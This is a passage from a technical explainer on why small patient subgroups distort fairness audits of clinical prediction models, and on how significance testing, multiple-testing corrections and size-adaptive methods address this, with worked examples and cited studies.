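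Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test separate thresholds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already explained that separate thresholds are difficult for combined groups, because every combined group needs its own and a threshold is unreliable when the group is small. In the intensive care audit, only five Black women with "Other" insurance died, so a threshold meant to catch 80% of deaths in that group would be set by one patient's score.

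## Why small groups rise to the top of a ranking

Small groups have more sampling error than large ones, so their measured results fall further above or below their true values. A ranking by measured result therefore tends to put small groups at both the top and the bottom, even when the model works equally well for every group.

### The square-root law

Suppose a model's true sensitivity in a group is p. Score each positive as 1 if the model flags the patient and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of one score (its average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p). The variances of independent scores add up, so the number flagged among n positives has a variance of np(1 − p). Sensitivity is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n²:

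variance of the measured sensitivity = np(1 − p)/n² = p(1 − p)/n.

The square root of this is the standard error, as in the ADNEX example. With four times as many positives, it halves, and with a hundred times as many, it falls to a tenth. The derivation assumes that the scores are independent. If the same few patients appear repeatedly, as in some hospital data, the true standard error is larger than the formula gives.

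*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) traces several expensive mistakes to ignorance of this law. For example, the US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer and those with the highest both tend to have small populations. In a county of 100 people, no cancer deaths means a rate of zero, and a single death puts the county among the worst in the country. Both sets of counties are mostly rural, lie in the Midwest, South and West, and are often next to each other. Looking at only one set could suggest an explanation based on rural life, such as clean air and fresh food for the low rates or poverty and poor medical care for the high ones.

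Schools follow the same pattern. Supporters of small schools had pointed out that many of the best-performing schools were small. Wainer and a colleague checked this using fifth-grade reading scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. If size made no difference, one or two of the 50 smallest schools should have been among the 50 best. Six were, but nine were among the 50 worst, and across all the schools, size had almost no relation to scores.

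Auditors are more at risk of making this mistake than school reformers were, because they mostly look at the top of the ranking, where the worst results are, and don't notice the small groups at the bottom that did well by chance. They can also easily find a plausible explanation for almost any group at the top, as was the case with the rural counties.

### Positives, not patients

For sensitivity, n is the number of positives. Suppose two groups each have 400 patients and a true sensitivity of 0.80. In one group 40% of patients have the disease, which gives 160 positives and a standard error of 0.03. In the other only 4% have it, which gives 16 positives and a standard error of 0.10. A table of group sizes would not show this difference. The second group has the smaller standard error for the false positive rate, because it has more healthy patients.

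A ranking by missed cases therefore tends to put groups in which the disease is rare, such as younger adults, near the top. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* scores each attribute in a stroke model by adding its gap in miss rates to its gap in false positive rates, for a maximum of 2. Age and type of work both scored 1.52. The paper attributes the result for age to strokes being rare among younger patients and hard to detect. That may be true, but a miss rate is also unstable when cases are rare, and the gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

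### Fifteen groups with nothing wrong

Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 0.80 in each of 15 separate groups, and each group has five positives. Five was also the median number of deaths per cell in the intensive care audit. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each result:

| Flagged, out of five | Measured sensitivity | Probability in one group | Expected number of groups, out of 15 |
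|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.328 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.410 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.205 | 3.1 |
| 2 or fewer | 0.40 or less | 0.058 | 0.9 |

A result of 0.40 or less is unusual in any one group. But the auditor looks at 15, and the chance that at least one of them shows it is

1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁵ ≈ 0.59.

In about six audits out of ten, the model would appear to miss at least three of every five patients in the top-ranked group, although it really misses one in five. Almost every audit would also contain a group with a perfect score. The measured gap between the best and worst groups would average 0.54, although the true gap is zero. It would average about 0.20 with 50 positives in each group, and about 0.06 with 500.

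### The winner's curse

A group's measured result is its true result plus sampling error. Picking the worst of many measured results selects for both poor true results and unlucky samples, so the chosen group's measured result tends to be worse than its true result. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In the example, the lowest of the 15 measured sensitivities is 0.46 on average, but the expected sensitivity in new patients from that group would be 0.80.

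The same selection can push a real failure down the list. A sixteenth group with 100 positives and a true sensitivity of only 0.60 would be the only group the model fails, and it would have enough patients for a good estimate of its sensitivity. Yet in about 78% of audits, at least one of the 15 small groups would rank above it.

The audit pipeline in *From Biomedical Datasets* automatically gives first priority to the attribute with the largest measured gap in miss rates, which was gender in the HIV trial data described earlier. Choosing the largest of several gaps makes an overestimate more likely.

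### Correcting the overall spread

Many audits condense the results for all groups into one number, such as the gap between best and worst. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six such numbers, including the largest distance from the average, the average distance and the variance across groups. All six tend to come out too high. Sampling error moves some groups' results up and others down, but either movement takes a group away from the average. Because distances can't be negative, these errors don't cancel.

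In their simulation, Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 people into equal groups, varying the number of groups from five to 150. The overestimate grew with the number of groups, because each group became smaller. This can distort comparisons between attributes. For example, a model might seem less fair by language than by age only because the data contain 40 languages but 15 age bands.

For the variance, the size of the overestimate has a simple formula:

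expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

In the 15-group example, the true variance is zero and each squared standard error is 0.16/5 = 0.032, so the auditor would expect to measure a variance of 0.032, or a standard deviation of 0.18. To correct for this, the auditor estimates each group's standard error, squares it, and subtracts the average of the squares from the measured variance. If the result is negative, the auditor reports zero.

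The correction tends to be too small when groups are very small. An auditor doesn't know the true sensitivity and has to put the measured one into the standard error formula, which gives zero for a group where the model flagged all five positives. With five positives per group, the correction removes on average only four fifths of the excess. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n in the formula fixes this shortfall.

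Bootstrap intervals bring the overestimate back because redrawing patients from a sample adds a second round of sampling error. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance, the 95% intervals for the variance never contained the true value of zero in 1,000 runs, with or without the simple correction. Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both rounds of error, nearly twice the original amount. Its intervals contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of runs, depending on the scenario.

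The choice of interval changed the conclusion for a model that predicts income from US census records. With the ordinary intervals, sensitivity appeared to differ between racial groups and between age groups, but the double-corrected intervals for both differences included zero.

A corrected variance near zero means there is little evidence of differences between groups overall. One group among 40 could still be badly served, because a single group barely changes the variance. A high value doesn't identify which group has the problem.

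### The smallest gap an audit could detect

An auditor can calculate in advance how large a disparity would have to be before the data could reveal it. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that a test would usually detect, where "usually" conventionally means 80% of the time. That percentage is the test's power. *KAISEN* uses this formula for a gap between two groups:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

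Here n is the number of positives in each group and p is the rate under comparison. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. The 2 is there because both groups have sampling error. *KAISEN* sets p at 0.30. A p of 0.70 gives the same answer, so the following figures apply to a model that misses about 30% of cases:

| Positives in each group | Minimum detectable effect |
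|---|---|
| 5 | 81 percentage points |
| 10 | 57 |
| 30 | 33 |
| 100 | 18 |
| 300 | 10 |
| 1,320 | 5 |

If one patient in ten has the disease, each group needs 13,200 patients to include 1,320 positives. The test set of the intensive care audit contained 494 deaths in total. Smaller gaps are detectable when only one of the groups is small. The smallest detectable gap is about 33 points when both groups have 30 positives, but about 23 points when one of them is very large. The formula is only a rough guide for the smallest groups.

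Low power also exaggerates the gaps that reach significance. Suppose the true gap is 10 points and each group has 30 positives. The measured gap has to exceed about 23 points to be significant, so any significant result will be more than double the true gap. This is the winner's curse again, here caused by selecting only results that pass the significance threshold.

No result from a group below a certain size would be convincing. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such "resolution limits" for the share of people to whom a model gives a negative prediction, and the same reasoning works for sensitivity. Suppose sensitivity is 0.80 outside the group, and the auditor counts a result as evidence of a problem only if chance would produce one at least as bad less than 5% of the time. A group with one positive can't meet that threshold, because the model would miss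 that patient 20% of the time even if its sensitivity there were also 0.80. The model would have to miss at least four of five positives, eight of 20, or 28 of 100.

### Large gaps and strong evidence

*KAISEN*, published in July 2026, compared the size of gaps with the evidence for them across 16 simulated diseases and 15 patient attributes. Its gap is the largest difference between any two groups in sensitivity or in false positive rate, whichever is greater. These are some of the results, averaged over the diseases:

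| Attribute | Largest gap | Positives in the smallest group | Minimum detectable effect | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance combined | 0.703 | 3 | 1.02 | not tested |
| Area deprivation | 0.542 | 7 | 0.67 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.274 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.185 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 0.095 | 112 | 0.17 | 16 of 16 |
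| Sex | 0.034 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The largest gap in the study was for a combination of attributes whose smallest group had about three positives. By this formula, that group's minimum detectable effect is above 1, the largest possible gap, so the group was too small to reliably detect a disparity of any size.

Ranking the 15 single attributes by raw gap gave an order that only loosely matched their order by number of significant results, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 would mean identical orders). Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable effect raised the correlation to 0.78.

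The gap between age groups was larger than the gap between disability groups, but it was never statistically significant, while the disability gap always was. The smallest age group had 30 positives, compared with 112 in the smallest disability group. An auditor who read "not significant" as "no disparity" would have flagged disability and cleared age, even though the data were not enough to determine whether the model had an age disparity.

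The minimum detectable effect shouldn't be used as a strict cutoff. Twelve of the 15 attributes had a gap smaller than their minimum, but seven of those twelve were still significant in every disease. One likely reason is that the calculation assumes both groups are the size of the smallest one, while the largest gap may be between bigger groups or in the false positive rate. The tests also pooled three simulated cohorts. Because all the patients were simulated, the gaps are not evidence about real hospitals.

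### The same problem in hospital data

The uncertainty is just as large with real patients. Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, tested a published model that grades aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from ultrasound scans. They used three test sets of about 120 scans each. Balanced accuracy is the average share of correct answers across the three grades of disease:

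| Patients | Scans in each test set | Balanced accuracy in each test set | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 105, 100, 106 | 74%, 71%, 77% | 74% | 63–84% |
| Black | 5, 4, 4 | 33%, 83%, 67% | 63% | 0–100% |
| Asian | 6, 7, 7 | 63%, 58%, 44% | 60% | 33–100% |
| Latino | 4, 8, 3 | 100%, 100%, 67% | 89% | 33–100% |

The small groups hold both the top and the bottom places, as the small schools in Pennsylvania did. The interval for white patients is 21 points wide. The others are 67 to 100 points wide, and an interval from 0 to 100% excludes no possible value. A second model in the study had an AUROC of 1 for Latino patients in two of the test sets and 0 in the third, which contained three scans from Latino patients. Feeney and colleagues concluded that the data could not show whether either model was suitable for these groups.

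Even a large dataset can have too few patients in groups that combine several attributes. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) used about 50,000 intensive care admissions to look for groups in which two models that predict death had different AUROCs. The study measured disagreement between models, not disparity between patients, but it had the same shortage of data. Three quarters of the groups defined by one attribute were large enough for adequate power, compared with 31% of those defined by two attributes and none of those defined by three. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest score, but that group lacked adequate power.

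Adu Bonsu also simulated an audit with one planted failure. Ranking by the raw gap put the failing group first in only 11% of runs. This rose to 75% when the ranking also took into account how many patients in the group die. Weighting by severity is reasonable when deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't make the gap any more certain.

### Minimum-size rules

The usual remedy is to leave out groups below a minimum size, and the extreme cases show why. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports audits of two models that Stanford hospital teams use or considered using to identify patients who may be near the end of life. A patient counted as positive if a doctor would not be surprised by the patient's death within a year or two. In several groups, a model flagged none of the one, two or three positive patients,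 so some of the smallest groups had a sensitivity of zero, the worst possible.

The bootstrap made these results look certain. If a group has only one positive patient and the model missed that patient, every redrawn sample contains the same missed patient, and the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0. The Wilson interval for the same result, zero out of one, is 0 to 0.79. Lu and colleagues therefore called a result inconclusive if the measure was based on fewer than ten patients.

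One group that passed that test was Hispanic or Latino men with their race recorded as "Other" among cancer inpatients. One of the models flagged none of the 13 positives in this group. With the model's overall sensitivity of 0.27, it would miss 13 positives in a row about 2% of the time, compared with about 39% for three in a row. The evidence is still imperfect because the 13 cases may include repeat admissions and the auditors looked at many groups.

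Other studies set the minimum as a share of the population, so the minimum count depends on the size of the dataset. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) considered only intersectional groups that made up at least 0.1% of patients. That was about 160 visits in its adult data and 22 in its data from a children's hospital. The children's data contained 28 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and 11 of these ended in admission, the outcome the models predicted. The study still reports a miss rate of 10% for the non-Hispanic boys in this group, with an interval from 0 to 29%.

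The cut-offs in published work vary widely, and most count patients:

| Study or tool | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 10 patients who count towards the measure |
| Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues | 16 members |
| SliceLine, default setting | 32 patients or 1% of the data, whichever is larger |
| Adu Bonsu | 50 patients in the training data, for groups defined by two attributes |
| Al Noman and colleagues, main comparison | 100 patients and five deaths |
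| Lett and colleagues | 0.1% of the population |

A cut-off removes the most extreme results, but small groups can still rank high by chance. If the 15 groups in the earlier example had ten positives each instead of five, the chance that at least one shows a sensitivity of 0.40 or less would fall from 59% to 9%. The chance that at least one shows 0.50 or less would still be 39%.

Excluding small groups disadvantages the patients in them. In the intensive care audit, requiring at least ten deaths per cell would remove more than half of the 30 cells. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. Readers may also assume that the model works for any group the audit doesn't mention. An auditor who picks the cut-off after seeing the results can choose which failures to report. In FairLens, a minimum of 25 visits would have removed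 the top-ranked group, which had 23, while a minimum of 20 would have kept it.

A minimum group size is easier to defend as a rule for drawing conclusions than as a rule for deciding what to publish. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating small groups without a significant result as unresolved, a category much like the "no-power zone" described earlier, and reporting their raw gaps, intervals, counts and minimum detectable effects. The auditor can still leave these groups out of the ranking.

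### Merging small groups into "Other"

Merging keeps every patient in the audit and produces a group large enough to measure. Whether it helps depends on whether the merged communities have the same problem. Suppose sensitivity is 0.80 for most patients, and five small communities have 20 positives each. Using the limits given earlier, an auditor can test each community separately (at least eight misses out of 20) or test all five as one group (at least 28 misses out of 100).

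| True sensitivity | Chance of detection when merged | Chance of detection when separate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 in all five communities | about 94% | 40% for each community |
| 0.50 in one community, 0.80 in the other four | about 36% | 87% for the failing community |

Merging the five communities makes the failure much easier to find if the model is moderately worse for all of them. If the model fails only one community badly, merging hides a failure that the auditor would probably have found by testing each one separately. Five separate tests produce more false alarms than one, but even with a threshold five times as strict, the auditor has about a 75% chance of finding the failing community.

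"Other" is an especially poor merged group because its members often share nothing except how the hospital recorded them. In Lett and colleagues' children's hospital data, "Other" was the largest race category, with 38% of visits, and it included people who declined to answer or could not. Feeney and colleagues checked the health records behind their "Other" category and found that most of its members were Asian or had no recorded race, so they could then report Asian patients as a group.

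A result for "Other" is also hard to act on. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, the researchers marked the group "Other or Unknown" (1,826 of the 9,806 test patients) for correction because its calibration gap was 3 percentage points. A single correction would change the predictions for every community in the group, including any for which the model was already accurate.

When auditors have to merge small groups, it can be better to drop an attribute. For example, they can merge Asian women aged 25 to 45 on Medicaid with all other Asian women aged 25 to 45. The larger group still has a clear meaning, and a doctor can judge whether its members are likely to share the same cause of error.

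## Testing many groups without false findings

A hypothesis test measures how easily sampling error alone could produce a group's poor result. It starts from a null hypothesis of no real difference, such as that the model's true sensitivity is the same in the group as in all other patients. The auditor then calculates the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the null hypothesis is true. Most researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

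A two-sided test counts gaps in either direction. An auditor looking for failures can use a one-sided test, which counts only results that are worse for the group.

### Three tests for a single group

Suppose a test set has 500 positives and the model flags 400 of them, for a sensitivity of 0.80. One group has five of these positives, and the model flags two.

The two-proportion test divides the gap by its standard error:

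z = (p₁ − p₂)/√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the sensitivities in the group and in everyone else, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of positives in each, and p is the sensitivity in all positives. The group has a sensitivity of 0.40 on five positives and the others have 0.80 on 495, so z is −2.25. On a normal curve, a value this low has a probability of 0.012, which looks significant.

Fisher's exact test doesn't use the normal curve. If the model's 100 misses fell at random among the 500 positives, the chance that three or more fell among these five would be 0.057. This p-value is nearly five times the one from the normal curve and is above 0.05. The exact figure is the right one because a group of five can only have zero to five misses, and a smooth curve describes so few possible results badly.

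A common rule of thumb is to trust the two-proportion test only if each side of the comparison is expected to have at least five flagged and five missed patients. At a sensitivity of 0.80, each side needs at least 25 positives. The exact test works at any size but is conservative in small groups, because its p-value can take only a few values. In a group of five positives, three misses are not significant at the 5% level and four have a p-value of 0.006, so the actual rate of false findings is 0.6% rather than 5%.

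In a permutation test, the auditor shuffles the group labels among the positives many times and recalculates the gap after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed gap. For sensitivity, this gives the same answer as Fisher's test, apart from a little simulation noise. Permutation is more useful for measures with no simple formula, such as the Wasserstein distance in FairLens. The bootstrap band in FairLens works in much the same way.

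A permutation test is also valid in small groups, but it needs enough shuffles, since 999 of them cannot give a p-value below 0.001. It also treats patients as interchangeable, so if an auditor shuffles ill and healthy patients together, a small p-value may only show that the disease is more common in one group. When testing sensitivity, the auditor can avoid this by shuffling group labels among the ill patients only.

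### Patients with several visits

All three tests assume that the records are independent. If a model misses a patient's heart failure at one visit, it will probably miss it at the next, so a second visit adds less evidence than a second patient. A standard formula for the effective number of records is

n/(1 + (m − 1)r),

where n is the number of visits, m is the number per patient and r is the correlation between results for the same patient. Take 20 positive visits by five patients, four each, with a correlation of 0.5. They carry as much information as eight independent patients. A test that treats them as 20 will give p-values that are too small.

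The auditor can fix this by resampling whole patients. In a bootstrap, the auditor draws patients and includes every visit from each one. Adu Bonsu did this 2,000 times in the study of disagreement between two intensive care models. In a permutation test, the auditor shuffles group labels between patients, keeping each patient's visits together. The permutation test fails when a patient's insurance or age band changed between visits. The auditor can then use the bootstrap, where every visit keeps its own labels, or pick one visit per patient at random and run an exact test.

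FairLens drew its random sets from visits rather than patients. A random set of 23 visits will usually come from about 23 people, but the 23 visits at the top of its ranking may have come from fewer, so the band may be too narrow for that group.

### One threshold, 340 groups

A single test with a threshold of 0.05 gives a false alarm at most one time in 20. FairLens scored 340 groups. If an auditor flags every group above the 95th percentile of random groups of its size, and the model has no real failures, the expected number of flags is

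340 × 0.05 = 17.

A band that covers the middle 95% leaves 2.5% above it, which gives eight or nine false flags on average. Overlap between groups doesn't change this average, but it makes the count vary more from audit to audit. A few unlucky patients can push a group above the band together with its parent groups and subgroups, so one audit may have hardly any false flags and another dozens.

### Two corrections on the same list

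The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten groups, the audit flags a group only if its p-value is at or below 0.05/10 = 0.005. The chance of any false flag in the whole audit is then at most 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that were flagged wrongly. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank i a limit of i × 0.05/10. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that group and every group above it. Here are both methods on ten invented p-values:

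| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | both |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | both |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.030 | neither |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.005 | 0.035 | neither |
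| 8 | 0.380 | 0.005 | 0.040 | neither |
| 9 | 0.600 | 0.005 | 0.045 | neither |
| 10 | 0.850 | 0.005 | 0.050 | neither |

Without correction, the auditor would flag six groups. Using Benjamini–Hochberg, the auditor flags five, and using Bonferroni, two. The fourth group's p-value is above its own limit, but the group is still flagged under Benjamini–Hochberg because the fifth group's p-value is within its limit.

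Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, where a false flag wastes some of an analyst's time, while Bonferroni is better for a claim that has to be reliable on its own, such as a public statement that a model fails a named community.

### What overlap does to each correction

Himmelreich and colleagues discuss the Bonferroni correction only for groups that don't overlap. Its guarantee holds for any groups, but overlap makes it stricter than necessary. For example, Black women and Black women over 65 may be nearly the same patients in a sample, but the correction is as strict as it would be for two unrelated groups.

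Benjamini–Hochberg's usual guarantee requires p-values that are independent or tend to rise and fall together. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, proved that p-values from overlapping groups meet this condition in large samples if each patient's result is a yes or no, as with sensitivity, and the comparison value is known in advance, such as a fixed standard. Their proof does not cover comparisons with an average calculated from the same patients, but in their experiments on US census data the false discovery rate stayed well below its 10% limit even with such an average.

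Nested groups also inflate the count of discoveries. Suppose the model performs poorly for Black patients, and the auditor correctly flags nine overlapping groups of them. The limit for the tenth-smallest p-value is ten times the limit for the smallest, so an unrelated group can be flagged on weak evidence. One false flag in ten is only 10%, so the false discovery rate still counts as controlled, but a hospital would read the ten flags as two findings, one of them false.

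### Groups too small to pass

Return to a model with a sensitivity of 0.80. In a group with three positives, the chance of missing all three is

0.2³ = 0.008.

That result would be significant in a single test. In an audit of 30 groups, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/30 = 0.0017, so it is not significant, even though no worse result is possible. Missing four of four has a probability of 0.0016, which is just below the threshold. With 340 groups, the model would have to miss six of six for the result to be significant.

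In the intensive care audit with 30 cells, the median cell had five deaths. If sensitivity elsewhere were 0.80, such a cell would meet the Bonferroni limit for significance only if the model missed all five deaths, since four misses give a p-value of 0.007. Even if the true sensitivity in that cell were 0.40, a severe failure, the model would miss all five only about 8% of the time. Benjamini–Hochberg doesn't help if this is the only failing group, because its limit for the smallest p-value is the same as Bonferroni's.

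### Size-adaptive testing

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* bases the choice of test on the counts. For sensitivity, the four counts are flagged and missed positives in the group, and flagged and missed positives among everyone else. If all four are at least 30, the auditor uses a Wald test, which is similar to the two-proportion test but estimates the standard error separately for the group and for everyone else. Otherwise, the auditor uses a Bayesian test.

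The Wald test is unreliable in tiny groups because the group's estimated standard error can be zero. In the paper's census example, a model predicted who had a high income, and one group consisted of two girls under 18 whose recorded race was "Other". The model predicted a high income for neither girl, compared with about 20% of everyone else. The Wald and bootstrap intervals for the gap both ran from −0.204 to −0.192, which is far too narrow for a group of two. The Bayesian interval ran from −0.19 to 0.49.

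The Bayesian test works like this:

1. The auditor starts with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. The default is flat, so every sensitivity from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. In practice this means adding one to each of the four counts.
2. A computer draws thousands of plausible pairs of sensitivities, one for the group and one for everyone else, and calculates the gap for each pair.
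3. The middle 95% of these gaps form a credible interval. If it excludes zero, the auditor flags the group.

The choice of 30 seems safe. When the researchers varied the switching point on the census data, a minimum count of one produced 1,159 flags across all groups and 20 random splits. A minimum of 30 produced 1,097, and higher values barely changed the number. The 62 extra flags at a minimum of one probably came from using the Wald test on groups too small for it.

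The size-adaptive test also avoids a weakness of fixed cut-offs, which can flag a small group under one split of the data but not another. On the COMPAS reoffending data, a rule that flagged any gap above 0.10 did so for one small group in about half of the researchers' splits, while the size-adaptive test never flagged that group.

The flat prior matters in the smallest groups, however. If sensitivity elsewhere is known to be 0.80, the probability that the group's true sensitivity is at least as high equals the exact p-value the group would have with one more missed patient. For three misses out of three, this probability is 0.0016, the same as the exact p-value for four out of four. The prior supplies the additional evidence because it treats a sensitivity of 0.10 as just as likely as 0.80. With this prior, the test flags a group after two misses out of two, a result that a model with a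 true sensitivity of 0.80 would produce 4% of the time. The paper acknowledges that even a flat prior is a modelling choice, and it also tests priors based on the training data.

The procedure takes one group at a time, so an auditor with many groups still has to correct for multiple testing.

### Ranking by significant excess

A test gives a yes-or-no answer, but auditors also need to rank groups by priority. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, from November 2026, defines a score called the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval for the gap. If the interval includes zero, the score is zero.

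In this invented example, sensitivity outside each group is 0.80, measured on enough patients that its sampling error is negligible. The intervals come from the size-adaptive method.

| Group | Flagged | Gap | 95% interval for the gap | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 5 | −0.40 | −0.68 to −0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 60 of 100 | −0.20 | −0.30 to −0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 13 of 20 | −0.15 | −0.37 to 0.02 | 0 |
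| D | 760 of 1,000 | −0.04 | −0.07 to −0.01 | 0.01 |

Group A ranks first by raw gap, but group B ranks first by significant excess because it has both a large gap and many patients. Group D, with a tiny gap and a thousand positives, stays near the bottom, although ranking by p-value would put it well above A.

The paper averages the score over groups to compare models. The score treats gaps in either direction alike, so a ranking of failures should leave out groups that do better. The paper also calculates the score from uncorrected intervals, so testing many groups makes it more likely that some will get high scores by chance. If A to D were four of 30 groups and the auditor widened the intervals with a Bonferroni correction, B would keep a score of about 0.05 and the others would drop to zero.

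The score is best read as a cautious minimum for the gap. Groups that score zero all tie for last place, and these can include small groups with a real disparity, so the list still needs to show each group's count and raw gap.

### Guarantees for all groups at once

Cherian and Candès distinguish flagging groups for which a model does badly from certifying groups for which it does well, two tasks that ordinary tests don't separate. To certify a group, an auditor needs a bound, such as "sensitivity in this group is at most 5 points below average", and not just a non-significant gap.

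Their bounds hold for every group in the audit at once, with a chosen probability such as 95%. To calculate them, the auditor resamples the test set many times. In each resample, the auditor measures how far every group's gap has moved from its original value, rescales the movements to make large and small groups comparable, and keeps only the largest. The 95th percentile of these maximums sets the margin of error for all groups. When two groups share most of their patients, their gaps move together, so adding the second group hardly raises the maximums. The method therefore loses less power to overlap between groups than Bonferroni does.

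Very small groups would make the calculation unstable, so the method gives them wide margins. The cut-off in the paper's examples is 1% of the data, or about five deaths in a test set with 494 deaths. A group a quarter of the cut-off size gets a margin eight times as wide as the usual square-root rule would give.

The guarantee is also approximate in modest samples. In one simulation with 100 to 1,600 records, bounds that should have held for all groups in 90% of runs did so in 81% to 89%.

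Cherian and Candès accept a weaker guarantee for flagging groups than for certifying them, because a false alarm does less harm than a false certificate. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance rather than whether it differs from zero, so a very large group isn't flagged for a trivial difference. On COMPAS, with 6,781 defendants grouped by race, sex and age, they used a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a false discovery rate of 10%. The method flagged nearly every group under 25 for a high false positive rate.

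They also checked how often defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. This check flagged three groups whose high-risk ratings were less reliable than average: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three flags may be a single finding.

### A clinical audit with 158 groups

Adu Bonsu's September 2026 study applied a full set of corrections to 158 prespecified groups, but it tested for disagreement between two models rather than worse results for some patients. A required sample size could be calculated for 156 of the groups, and only 57 had adequate power.

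In nine groups, the two models' AUROCs differed by clearly more than a floor of 0.05. Only one of them, the 3,386 patients with a cardiac diagnosis, had adequate statistical power. No group met the study's full rule for high priority before or after a Romano–Wolf correction, which uses the bootstrap to account for overlap between groups.

In a simulation in the same study, the procedure falsely detected a disagreement 61% of the time in groups of 25 patients that had none. Corrections for multiple testing work only if each p-value is accurate, so dividing the significance threshold by 158 does not fix a test that relies on a large-sample formula in a group of 25.

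### How much data the worst group requires

Better tests can only go so far. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, proved a lower limit on the data that any test needs. The task is to tell a model with no gaps from one in which at least one group is a distance ε or more from the average. With groups of equal size, the number of records has to grow in proportion to

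number of groups/ε².

Doubling the number of groups doubles the number of positives required, and halving the gap quadruples it. For 30 groups and a gap of 10 percentage points, the formula gives at least 780 positives to keep the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate at or below 5%. For 120 groups, it gives about 3,100. The intensive care audit had 494 deaths in 30 cells of very unequal size. These numbers are only for deciding whether a failing group exists. An auditor who has to identify the group with confidence can't expect to need fewer.

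Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose an easier target than the single largest gap, a measure from finance called conditional value-at-risk. It averages the gaps over the worst-served groups, up to a chosen share of the total, such as a quarter. The number of records needed then grows with the square root of the number of groups, so four times as many groups need only twice as many records. If the auditor can choose which groups to sample, more groups need not require more records.

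Averaging over the worst groups dilutes a failure confined to one group. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 in 19 equal groups and 0.60 in the twentieth. The average is 0.79 and the largest gap is 19 points, but the average gap over the five worst groups is only 4.6 points. The method did well in the paper's simulations, but the model in them failed a fifth of all groups, which is the pattern an average detects best. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that the method could overlook rare groups. A hospital can use it to detect a widespread problem with combined groups, but not to identify which group to help.

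### The cost of correction for small groups

Strict correction for multiple testing reduces false findings, but it also makes real performance gaps harder to detect, especially in small groups. For example, an auditor might use exact tests on 30 groups, where true sensitivity is 0.60 in a group with 100 positives, 0.40 in a group with five positives, and 0.80 elsewhere.

| | Chance of detection, no correction | Chance of detection, Bonferroni |
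|---|---|---|
| 100 positives, sensitivity 0.60 | over 99% | 94% |
| Five positives, sensitivity 0.40 | 34% | 8% |

Correction only slightly reduces the chance of detecting a disparity in the large group, but it cuts the small group's already poor chance by three quarters, even though the model serves that group worse. A hospital that treats "no significant disparities after correction" as approval in effect places the burden of proof on patients in small groups.

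This objection is a sound reason not to rely on a corrected test alone, but there are better ways to assess small groups fairly than dropping the correction. An auditor who flags 17 groups by chance will send the hospital looking for faults that don't exist, and a real failure in a small group will be hard to find among those false findings.

If the auditor prespecifies a few groups, the correction counts only those. Missing three positives out of three, with a p-value of 0.008, is not significant when 30 groups are tested but is significant when six are, because the threshold is then 0.0083. The threshold is looser because fewer tests mean fewer chances of a false finding. The 5% significance level doesn't have to be split evenly, so a small group with a strong clinical reason for concern can get a larger share. The auditor has to fix the groups and their shares before anyone sees the results.

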